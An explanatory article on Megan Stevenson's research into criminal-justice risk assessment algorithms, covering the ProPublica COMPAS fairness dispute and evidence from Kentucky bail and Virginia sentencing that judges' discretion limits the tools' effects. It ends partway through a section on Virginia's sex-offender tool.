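# Megan Stevenson's argument that risk assessment algorithms change court outcomes less than expected

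## The dispute over biased risk scores and what Stevenson says it leaves out

Megan Stevenson is an economist and law professor at the University of Virginia who studies what happens in criminal courts after they adopt algorithms that predict reoffending. She argues that both advocates and critics expected these algorithms to change more than they have, because both studied the formula and paid little attention to the judges who use it.

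### What the tools do

A risk assessment tool uses a formula based on past cases to estimate a defendant's chance of a new arrest, a new conviction or a missed court date. The result is a risk score, usually a number or a label such as low, moderate or high risk. The inputs are usually ordinary facts, especially age and criminal record. Alex Chohlas-Wood, who ran a computational policy lab at Stanford, told a panel at UVA Law that you could probably calculate most of these scores on the back of a napkin.

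Judges consult the tools when setting bail and sentencing, and parole boards consult them before releasing someone from prison. Julia Dressel, a software engineer on the same panel, added that officials also use them to decide how closely to supervise people on probation and which programmes to offer prisoners. Bail decisions concern pretrial release, meaning freedom between arrest and the end of the case.

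A law or guideline has to attach a recommendation to a risk score, such as release without money bail for everyone at low risk, and somebody has to choose the cut-off. Even then, the judge usually has the legal power to decide otherwise. The tools are appealing partly because judges' decisions without them look so erratic. Chohlas-Wood's lab studied one jurisdiction where one judge detained half of the defendants who came to court and another released 90%, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between the cases.

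### The hopeful forecast

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated what better predictions might achieve. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases, then simulated a court in which the model, instead of the judge, chose which defendants to jail. In two often-quoted results, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the jailing rate unchanged, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with crime unchanged. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

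The main difficulty was that the records show crimes only for defendants whom judges chose to release, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done outside. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by using the fact that cases reach judges almost at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, so the extra people whom lenient judges release give some idea of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. In the working-paper version, the researchers also wrote that judges seemed to mistake noise in a case for information.

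This work is careful about prediction, but its simulation makes a strong assumption about courts. It assumes full compliance, where compliance is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation. Judges with discretion don't have to follow the recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged this gap, writing that realising the gains would require clarity about the link between predictions and decisions.

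### The COMPAS dispute

The fear that the tools would deepen racial disparity took hold in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. *Machine Bias* opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with some juvenile misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter from the street and then dropped them. COMPAS rated her risk at 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with armed robbery convictions, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and was rated 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary. The contrast is striking, but any tool that errs as often as COMPAS will produce many such pairs, including some with the races reversed.

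ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where its statistics came from. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and birth dates to criminal records and looked for a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. To analyze errors, they used 7,214 people with enough follow-up and counted any medium or high score (5 to 10) as "higher risk".

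The most widely reported figure was the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had labelled high risk. It was 44.85% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.45% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among people who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants. These figures count medium scores as high risk. When ProPublica reran the test counting only the top scores as high risk, the gap remained, and black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating.

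*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the way the reporters built their two-year sample included too many reoffenders. They made up 45.1% of that sample, compared with 36.2% of a corrected one. The error distorts any statistic that depends on how common reoffending is, but it barely changes the false positive rates, so the central finding still holds.

Northpointe disputed the conclusion for a different reason, arguing that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own table gives this some support. Among people with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. If anything, these scores slightly understated the risk for black defendants relative to white ones.

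### Why both sides could be right

Deborah Hellman, a philosopher of discrimination law at Virginia, explained at the UVA Law panel that calibration measures how well a score predicts what people do, while the false positive rate measures how the tool had scored people, given what they did. Arithmetic shows why a tool that passes one test must generally fail the other when two groups reoffend at different rates.

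Suppose, in an invented example, that a high-risk label means a 60% chance of reoffending and a low-risk label a 20% chance in both groups, so the tool is perfectly calibrated. Each group has 1,000 people, and 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B will reoffend. In each group, only one split between high-risk and low-risk labels is consistent with that rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 750 | 250 |
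| – will reoffend | 450 | 150 |
| – will not | 300 | 100 |
| Low-risk label | 250 | 750 |
| – will reoffend | 50 | 150 |
| – will not | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 100/700 = 14% |

Nobody has cheated, and the high-risk label means the same thing in both groups. Yet a person in Group A who will stay out of trouble is about four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as a person in Group B who will also stay out of trouble.

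Could a cleverer formula fix this? The false positive rate can be broken into three parts:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders who got that label. If v is 60% in both groups and p is higher in A, the false positive rates can match only if c is lower in A. To reduce A's false positive rate from 60% to B's 14%, the tool would have to label about 21% of A's reoffenders high-risk, compared with 50% of B's. Most of A's riskier people would then be labeled low-risk, which would create a different unfairness, because people with that label would have a 48% chance of reoffending in A and 20% in B.

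Real data show much the same pattern. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues (2019) built a nine-factor tool purely for research and applied it to more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. Within two years, 43% of black defendants, 34% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of white defendants were arrested again. In the tool's top risk category, the rearrest rate was close to 70% for each group. Calibration was rougher in the middle, where 39% of black defendants labeled moderate-risk were rearrested, compared with 26% of white defendants. When the researchers merged the top two categories into a single high-risk group, the false positive rate was 23% for black defendants, 17% for Hispanic defendants and 10% for white defendants.

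People disagree about whether such a gap is unjust. In August 2016, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac published *Are criminal risk assessment scores racist?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution that accused ProPublica of several errors of reasoning. They wrote that a group with a higher recidivism rate will "mechanically" have a higher false positive rate even if the score is unbiased, so the disparity doesn't show whether the algorithm is biased. Hellman largely disagrees, arguing that calibration concerns what we ought to believe about people, whereas fairness concerns how we ought to treat them, and that unequal error rates at least suggest unfair treatment.

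The two positions are less opposed than they sound. The gap is poor evidence that the formula misestimates black defendants' risk, but it is decent evidence about who would be harmed by mistakes if courts followed the scores. Whether courts would follow them is far from certain.

### Adding the judge

Picard and colleagues calculated what would have happened if New York's judges had detained everyone above the high-risk line and nobody below it. In that scenario, 37% of black defendants, 29% of Hispanic defendants and 18% of white defendants would have been jailed before trial. They stated explicitly that this assumes judges adhere strictly to the scores. They also tested a rule that let judges detain only people with both a violent charge and a higher-risk score, and concluded that it might reduce both overall detention and the racial disparity. The two exercises used the same scores but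 assumed that judges would use them differently.

Stevenson argues that real judges differ from the imaginary ones, and the invented groups show how much that difference can matter. Suppose judges see the labels but mostly follow their own instincts, detaining 30% of the people labelled high risk and 25% of those labelled low risk in both groups. Among A's 500 people who would not reoffend, they jail 90 labelled high risk and 50 labelled low risk, or 28%. Among B's 700, they jail 30 and 150, or 25.7%. Among people who would not reoffend, the share labelled high risk differs by 46 percentage points between the groups, but the share jailed differs by only about two.

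If the same judges were somewhat harsher with Group A and detained 40% of its high-risk people, A's figure would rise to 34%, while B's would stay the same. The gap would more than triple without any change to the formula. Discretion can even open a wider gap than the one in the labels. If judges followed the labels exactly in B, but in A detained half of the low-risk people as well as all the high-risk ones, they would jail 80% of A's non-reoffenders and 14% of B's.

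In the mild case, judges who detain 30% of one group and 25% of the other are hardly sorting people by risk. They avoid the disparity that worries critics, but they also lose most of what Kleinberg and colleagues hoped to gain, which would disappoint reformers.

The example also lacks a baseline. Whether 34% against 25.7% is a bad result depends on what those judges were doing before they had the scores. In the Brookings commentary, Stevenson and Doleac had asked whether the tools increase or decrease racial disparities compared with judges' own subjective decisions, which they called one of the most important policy questions. ProPublica's data could not show which, because they contained no comparison with judges working without the scores.

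Another difficulty described in the commentary is that scores influence how courts treat people, which in turn influences whether they reoffend. This complicates any attempt to judge a tool by what defendants later do. If a court orders drug counselling because of a high score and the person does not reoffend, the score may have been wrong or the counselling may have worked. Stevenson and Doleac instead proposed an experiment in which randomly chosen judges would receive the tool and the others would carry on as before, so that sentences, incarceration and recidivism could be compared.

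### Stevenson's claim

Stevenson's general claim is that a tool's effects on jail, crime and racial disparity depend on context, incentives and the details of implementation. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) gave a shorter version in a policy brief, writing that the tools' effects "depend crucially on how judges use them".

"Less than expected" can refer to different expectations. A tool may change outcomes less than full compliance with its recommendations would, deliver less than a simulation predicted, or widen racial gaps less than critics feared. A finding on one of these does not settle the others. A court could easily fall far short of the gains Kleinberg's simulation predicted and still make racial disparities worse.

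Much of Stevenson's public work has accordingly been about judges. In 2018 she, David Robinson and Hannah Sassaman wrote a guide to pretrial risk assessment for judges. In an op-ed for The Hill, she called for proper hearings with defence counsel present, noting that in many places people lose their freedom after a one-minute hearing. She also wanted courts to publish how judges use the scores and with what results, so that voters who elect judges could hold them to account, an incentive that a better formula would not provide.

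Stevenson cites evidence from two states in her talks and interviews. She told The Intercept (2020) that Kentucky's bail judges were "going back to their prior ways" after an initial burst of change. In Virginia, sentencing judges did respond to the scores, but incarceration did not fall overall, according to the abstract of Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). In *Megan Stevenson on Algorithmic Risk Assessment*, an episode of the legal scholarship podcast Ipse Dixit, she began with the purposes of punishment. If one purpose of prison is incapacitation, keeping people from committing crimes by locking them up, then somebody has to guess who would commit them, and a tool is meant to guess more efficiently. Garrett and Monahan (2020) share her doubts about what follows in practice. In *Judging Risk*, they complain that the debate has largely neglected how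 decision-makers use the tools, and they set out to explain why decision-makers so often use them inconsistently.

Stevenson does not defend the tools, although she criticized ProPublica. Even the Brookings commentary granted that scores built on past arrests could well carry over some of the bias in policing. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the practice to the 1920s and to the belief that an inborn criminal class causes most crime. Parole boards then had wide discretion over how long people stayed in prison, and the first statistical tools were meant to help them tell the "normals", who could reform, from those supposedly defective by birth, who could not. The sociologist Ernest Burgess built the first tool that a parole system adopted, and Illinois used it for decades. At Harvard, Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck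 wanted tribunals that could identify irredeemable adults and lock them up for life.

Stevenson and Cox do not think this history automatically condemns the use of risk scores today, but they see an uncomfortable echo of it in labelling people "high risk", applying that label to a disproportionate number of black defendants, and confining them for crimes they have not committed. At one point they write as though courts incarcerate whomever the algorithm rates as high risk, which is hard to reconcile with Stevenson's own findings about judges. In a footnote closer to her usual position, they point out that a court could use the same scores to offer people support, and that a judge relying on intuition alone could reproduce the old eugenic logic.

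## Kentucky: bail judges who set the default aside

Kentucky has scored arrested people for pretrial risk since 1976, but until 2011 judges could ignore the score when setting bail. That year the legislature, worried about the cost of a decade's growth in the jail and prison population, passed House Bill 463, which required judges to consider the score from June 2011. The law also made non-monetary release, which requires no upfront payment, the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, about 90% of the total. It set no default for the rest.

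McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, lists the twelve yes-or-no questions that determined the score. A pending case added seven points, a history of drug or alcohol abuse two, and the lack of a verified local address another two. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Alex Albright (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the typical bail decision in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A court employee told the judge the risk category by phone, but not the points, and the judge decided within minutes. To set the default aside, the judge only had to give a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

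### A large change in bail, a small one in release

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases to compare bail before and after the law. This kind of comparison is good at detecting sudden changes, because slow trends in crime or policing are unlikely to make judges' decisions jump in the month a law takes effect.

The comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same month, and House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages. Under one provision, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Some of the people easiest to release may therefore never have reached a bail judge, which would make the new default look less effective than it was. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of making judges hear the score from the effect of telling them what to do with it.

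Bail decisions did change quickly. Non-monetary release rose by 63% among low-risk defendants. Across all defendants it rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept. But the share of people who got out of jail before trial, by whatever route, rose only from 63% to 67%. (Stevenson's article gives those figures for all defendants, whereas the policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) attaches them to low- and moderate-risk defendants. With 90% of people in those two groups, the difference is probably small.)

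Bail decisions changed much more than release rates because most defendants were already getting out, many of them by paying. If a judge waives bail for someone whose family would have found the money, the family no longer has to pay, but the number of people in jail stays the same.

Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose with the extra releases. One possible reason is that people who have put up no money have less reason to come back. Ouss and Stevenson (2022), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, looked for that effect after prosecutors in Philadelphia sharply cut back low cash bail, and found no evidence of it. Pretrial detention had not changed in Philadelphia, so Kentucky's increases more likely came from having more people free before trial.

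Kentucky's results seem at first to contradict the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which jailing fell a long way while crime stayed level, but they test it only indirectly. The simulation released safer defendants in place of riskier ones, while Kentucky's legislature asked judges to be more lenient with nearly everybody. Stevenson concluded in an interview with The Intercept that there is "probably not a lot of low-hanging fruit" for cutting incarceration without raising crime.

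Judges set the default aside in more than two-thirds of the cases it covered. At the first bail decision, 29% of defendants received non-monetary release, compared with the 90% expected under full compliance. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that pretrial release among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had complied in every case. It actually rose by four percentage points.

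Judges differed widely in how often they granted non-monetary release to low- and moderate-risk defendants. The median judge granted it to 37% of them, some judges to more than 70%, and some to almost none.

A judge seems to have overridden the recommendation in the case of Demontez Campbell, although The Intercept presents the outcome as a consequence of his risk score. Police in Hardin County arrested Campbell for burglary in about 2018, after what he described as a domestic dispute. He came from Louisville, an hour away, had a record of theft and drug charges, and scored as moderate risk. The statutory default for a moderate score was release without money bail, but the judge set bail at $15,000. Campbell, who worked at Subway, couldn't pay, spent six months in jail and then pleaded guilty.

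### The return to old habits

The reform's modest gains faded. The Intercept reports that more than half of the initial rise in non-monetary release had disappeared by the start of 2016. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the overall release rate was lower than before the reform within a couple of years.

Non-monetary release stayed somewhat above its earlier level, while total release fell below its earlier level. Fewer people must have been getting out by paying, perhaps because judges were setting higher bail for those who still had to pay. The law may have had nothing to do with that. A before-and-after comparison is persuasive for the summer of 2011 but gets weaker with each later year, as the mix of arrests and the judges change.

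The judges' return to old habits is easier to explain. Nobody oversaw how they used the scores, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told The Intercept that judges often disregarded the tool.

In 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor tool that the Arnold Foundation had built from about 750,000 cases. The change made no difference to how many people were released or to racial disparities. This fits Stevenson's view that judges, rather than the formula, limited the effect of risk assessment. It doesn't prove that formulas never matter, since the old checklist may have predicted about as well as the PSA. In 2016 a group of 67 current and former prosecutors still called Kentucky's programme "very effective".

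Stevenson warns anyone planning an experiment that, because of this erosion, a trial covering only the first few months, when judges were most compliant, would have shown a much larger effect than the one that lasted. Random assignment of judges, which she and Doleac proposed in 2016, would account for other changes happening in the same month, but it would not fix the error from ending a trial too soon.

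### Who gained

Across the state, white defendants gained more from the law than black defendants. Stevenson traced this to judges in mostly white rural counties, who loosened bail more than judges elsewhere. Within any one county, the gains for black and white defendants were similar.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose judges in a rural county with 95 white and 5 black defendants raise the rate of non-monetary release by 20 percentage points for both races, while judges in a city with 60 white and 40 black defendants raise it by 5 points for both. No judge has treated the two races differently, but across the two places combined the rate rises by about 14 points for white defendants and about 7 for black defendants.

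Albright (2024), an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, seems at first to contradict this. Before the law, black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received non-monetary release at similar rates. The new recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for black defendants, controlling for their exact scores, so people with the same score and recommendation were treated differently.

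The racial difference arose mostly because black and white defendants tended to appear before different judges, who responded differently to the law. When Albright accounted for each judge's response, three-quarters of the difference disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges whose share of black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less.

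The two findings agree. Albright's main comparison is between judges who saw the same score, while Stevenson's is within the same county. It is still unclear why judges in more racially mixed places responded less. Their experience, local crime rates and whether they had faced an opponent in the 2010 election did not explain it. The link lost its statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so it may reflect something about cities other than their racial mix.

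The Intercept described a 2019 study of race and moderate risk scores without naming its author, then quoted Stevenson on it, so a reader could mistake the study for hers. It was almost certainly by Albright, who had presented work on Kentucky bail decisions that July in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Stevenson said that "for white defendants, moderate risk was interpreted as low risk", which suggests that individual judges read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. Albright's later breakdown by judge can't rule that out, but it shows that such differences could explain only a little of the racial gap.

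Albright calculates that if judges had followed the recommendation every time, black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive non-monetary release, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. The scores, which critics feared would widen disparity, therefore account for roughly a third of the gap, and judges' uneven use of discretion accounts for the rest.

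People who accept the same figures may still disagree about who gained from a reform. The COMPAS dispute showed that measures of fairness for scores can conflict, and *The Importance of Base-Rates in Differential Impact* (Ouss and Stevenson, 2025) makes a similar point about the effects of a reform. In a thread about the paper, Stevenson (2025) gave an example in which 30% of black defendants and 90% of white defendants would have received non-monetary release without a reform, and the reform raises both rates by 10 percentage points.

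The two groups gain equally in absolute terms, but relative to their starting rates, black defendants gain three times as much. However, such a reform can only help people who would otherwise have had to pay. Of every 100 black defendants, 70 would have had to pay, and the reform helped 10 of them, or 14%. Of every 100 white defendants, only 10 would have had to pay, and the reform helped all of them.

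The table puts this example beside the same calculations for Kentucky, using Albright's estimates.

| | Example: black | Example: white | Kentucky: black | Kentucky: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-monetary release before | 30% | 90% | 30% | 31% |
| Rise in percentage points | 10 | 10 | 9.4 | 17.5 |
| Rise relative to the starting rate | 33% | 11% | 32% | 56% |
| Share of possible beneficiaries reached | 14% | 100% | 13% | 25% |

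In Kentucky all the measures agree, because black and white defendants had almost the same baseline. In Philadelphia they disagreed. Black defendants gained the most from a bail reform there in absolute terms, but among the people the reform could have helped, white defendants were more likely to benefit. Ouss and Stevenson prefer to measure the share of possible beneficiaries who benefited when the question is how a reform affected the people it might have helped. That seems right for that question, but the absolute rise is still the measure to use for how many more black defendants avoided cash bail.

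### The case that recommendations do work

Albright's main result is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of Kentucky. Albright studied whether a recommendation changes decisions even when the judge learns nothing new about the defendant. Kentucky made this possible because the scores were available both before and after the recommendations began in June 2011.

Defendants with 13 and 14 points were nearly identical in risk, but after the law only those with 13 came with a recommendation of release. Those with 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive non-monetary release. Some of that gap has other causes, since judges also heard that these defendants were "moderate" instead of "high" risk, and defendants with 14 points more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2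 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of non-monetary release among defendants with 14 points.

Some judges may never have looked at the scores until the law required it, in which case the labels were partly new as well. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already been consulting the scores in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimate to as little as 4.6 points, or about 30%, which is why the published range for these marginal cases is 30 to 40%.

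Albright's explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake, but nobody can see the mistake of jailing a person who would have behaved. In Albright's model the judge compares two expected costs:

cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame for it

cost of money bail = chance that the person stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing them

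In an invented example, releasing a defendant carries a 10% chance of misconduct, which would bring the judge 10 units of blame, so the expected burden is 1 unit. Money bail carries a 40% chance of detention, which has a burden of 2 units, so the expected burden is 0.8 and the judge requires money. If a recommendation lets the judge point to the legislature and the blame falls to 7 units, the expected burden of release falls to 0.7. The judge then chooses release, although the defendant's risk has not changed.

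One result fits the blame explanation well. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, non-monetary release rose by about 15 points from a base of 66%. Judges could already see that these people were low risk, so the label can hardly have given them new information. But Albright did not measure blame directly, and other explanations would also fit. Some judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept the default than to give a reason for departing from it.

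Albright's findings contradict Stevenson's less than the percentages suggest. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, Albright finds a rise of 15 points from a base of 31%, close to the 13-point rise in Stevenson's data. Even after that rise, judges demanded money in more than half the cases where the default was release. Albright also measures the terms of bail, whereas Stevenson's most disappointing result is about how many people were released. And Albright's data stop in June 2013, so they miss much of the period in which judges returned to their old habits. If the recommendation protected judges from blame, that protection may have weakened over time.

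Albright's figures make the low compliance rate look less like defiance. A default that matched judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4, but the legislature set the cutoff at 14, which called for roughly tripling non-monetary release. Judges could greatly increase such releases and still have a low compliance rate.

### What Kentucky's judges would need

Stevenson and Doleac also thought that scores might give judges political cover, and the remedies in their 2018 brief mostly address judges' incentives. They cite evidence that judges sentence more harshly as re-election approaches. They want voters to watch judges' decisions throughout the term, and policymakers to consider changing how judges get and keep their posts. They write that it "may be little more than wishful thinking" to expect judges to go along with reforms until judges are free of political pressure.

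Their contrasting case is New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. Governors appoint New Jersey's judges, and both governors of the period, Chris Christie and Phil Murphy, championed reform. The contrast suggests that the way a state chooses its judges may matter, but New Jersey's law was a comprehensive overhaul, and comparing two states can't show how much each factor contributed.

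A legislature could instead take away judges' discretion. Kentucky lawmakers considered a bill that would have made the rules harsher by requiring judges to detain people with high scores and no longer requiring them to release people with low scores, but it died in committee.

In its presentation of the brief *Roadblock to Reform*, the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation, goes further than Stevenson and Doleac. It says criminal justice will never truly be fixed "unless we get politics out of the ways judges get and keep their jobs". Kentucky's figures support only part of that. Fear of voters may well explain why the state's judges as a group lean towards money bail. But all of them face election, and some followed the default most of the time while others almost never did. Elections could explain that difference only if some local electorates are far more forgiving than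 others, which Stevenson and Doleac did not measure.

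## Virginia: sentencing judges who kept their own priorities

Virginia's legislature appoints judges and decides every eight years whether to reappoint them, so they do not face voters. If elections were the main obstacle in Kentucky, risk scores should have changed court outcomes more in Virginia.

In the working paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied two tools that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s. The working paper contains most of the detailed figures. Their article of the same title (2024) reached the same main conclusions, but its *Online Appendix* (2023) revises many of the estimates.

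### One tool for leniency, one for severity

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened terms for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. A new sentencing commission built a tool to identify them, and courts across the state began using it in July 2002.

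The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years. The resulting worksheet applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It adds up points for age, gender, employment, marital status, the type of offence and criminal record. If the total falls below a cutoff, the judge sees a tick beside the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative is diversion, meaning probation or something similar, or a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison.

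Judges in Virginia could easily ignore the tick. The state's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who goes outside the recommended range must explain why in writing. The tick added diversion to the sentences that counted as following the guidelines and left the ordinary range in place. A judge who sent a low-risk defendant to jail as usual therefore didn't have to explain the decision, whereas Kentucky's judges at least had to give a reason.

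The other tool, in use since July 2001, covers people convicted of rape or sexual assault. It was meant to permit longer sentences, and it raises the upper end of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on the score.

### A real effect that added up to nothing

Stevenson and Doleac first tested whether the nonviolent tool influenced judges at all by comparing people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. The two groups had similar ages, records and offences, but only those below the cutoff were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. Those people were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In the appendix, Stevenson and Doleac estimate the difference at about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of nearly 11 months.

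To test whether the tool had changed overall outcomes, they compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who were not, in the two years before and the two years after July 2002. Anything that affected all sentencing in the state would affect both groups and cancel out. According to the appendix, the tool raised incarceration among eligible defendants by an estimated 1 percentage point, from a base of 79%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error includes a fall, but only of less than 1 point. New felony convictions within three years rose by just under 1 point, which could also be due to chance.

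A tool can shift sentences by 23% at the cutoff and change nothing overall, because the comparison there measures only the gap between people with a tick and people without one. That gap can come from lighter sentences for the first group, harsher sentences for the second, or both. Suppose that before the tool everyone near the cutoff had an 80% chance of incarceration, and that afterwards people with a tick have a 77% chance and those without one have an 83% chance. The gap is 6 points, but if the two groups are the same size, the average is still 80%.

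The law gave judges no new reason to sentence anyone more harshly, but they apparently treated an unticked box as a warning. The working paper estimates that sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

Judges also diverted only 44% of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion, and 16% of the rest. The tool's influence faded over time, as it had in Kentucky. The gap in sentences at the cutoff was widest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% to 35–40% by 2017.

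Even a reshuffle could have reduced crime by jailing the people most likely to reoffend, but the reshuffle was small and the predictions were weak. Virginia's tool scores a person who was reconvicted higher than one who was not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine-learning model with far more data and got 59%. They suspect that people convicted of similar low-level offences are hard to tell apart.

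If the tool had led judges to jail three more high-risk people in every hundred and divert three low-risk people in their place, a rough calculation suggests that this would have prevented new felony charges against only about 0.4 people per hundred. The calculation uses the working paper's estimate that jailing someone from the riskiest third of defendants is about 13 percentage points more likely to prevent a new felony charge than jailing someone from the safest third. The study could not have detected a fall that small, because its estimate for new charges has a margin of error of 1.6 points either way. It could easily have detected a fall of about a quarter, the scale that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for bail. About 40% of eligible defendants faced a new felony charge within three years, so a fall of a quarter would have been 10 points.

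### Youth as a reason for mercy

Stevenson and Doleac's main explanation is that judges were pursuing goals besides preventing crime. Being under 30 adds 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison add only nine. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, on the grounds that young people are impulsive, easily led and likely to grow out of crime.

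Virginia's judges kept to the tradition of leniency toward young defendants. Among people with the same score and guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23, whether or not the box recommending diversion was ticked. In the appendix, defendants under 23 got sentences roughly 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score and guideline recommendation before the same judge.

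To see how much this mattered, Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance by replacing the actual sentence of every defendant who had a risk score. In the simulation, low-risk defendants got no jail time, and everyone else got a sentence that depended only on their score and the guideline recommendation.

| Change for under-23s, relative to older defendants | What happened | Full compliance |
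|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

These figures come from the working paper's introduction, but its results table shows a simulated rise in sentence length closer to 45%. The tool made things worse for young defendants, but judges prevented most of the harm that following it strictly would have caused.

The data cannot prove that this was mercy, because a judge who underestimates how often young people reoffend would make the same decisions as one who knows the risk and thinks a 20-year-old deserves another chance. Mercy is the more plausible explanation, given the long and open tradition of leniency toward young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac's own risk model could not explain the departures from the tool, so judges do not seem to have been correcting the score by making better use of the recorded facts, though they may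 have been responding to information that isn't in any database.

If judges knowingly accept some extra risk from young defendants, studies that count every such decision as a prediction error exaggerate how much a tool could improve decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) discuss this as the "omitted payoff" problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in court. They point out that Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by studying bail, where the law told judges to consider only flight or rearrest. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are reluctant to jail teenagers in bail cases too.

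A judge needs to know how much age contributes to a risk score to weigh youth sensibly. Stevenson and Slobogin found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for risk of violence. In *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), the Prison Policy Initiative, a campaign group, asks readers to imagine sentencing a young woman and then learning that an "evidence-based" tool rates her high risk. The judge might take the rating as new information about her character when it mostly reflects her age, which the judge had already counted in her favour.

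### Race

White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get the low-risk label than black defendants with the same guideline recommendation. Previous incarceration contributed most to the difference in scores, followed by employment, gender and marital status. Critics could reasonably have expected the tool to widen the racial gap in sentences.

Across Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the risk assessment tool lengthened black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants' sentences, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 12% relative increase. The likely reason for the small effect is that judges already sentenced black defendants more harshly before they had the tool, so the scores added little to the existing gap.

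Racial disparities grew in the courts that used the tool most. Stevenson and Doleac picked out the half of judges whose decisions shifted most at the cutoff. In those judges' courts, black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants', and their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 points, though the second figure is statistically weak. The increase came partly from the scores and partly from judges' discretion, because judges were more likely to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. These judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Stevenson and Doleac call the result a red flag but don't draw a general conclusion from it.

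### Shorter sentences for rape

The sex-offender tool worked as planned at its first cutoff, and people just above the cutoff got sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. Yet after Virginia introduced the tool, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24% overall. The state convicts only a few hundred people of rape each year, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

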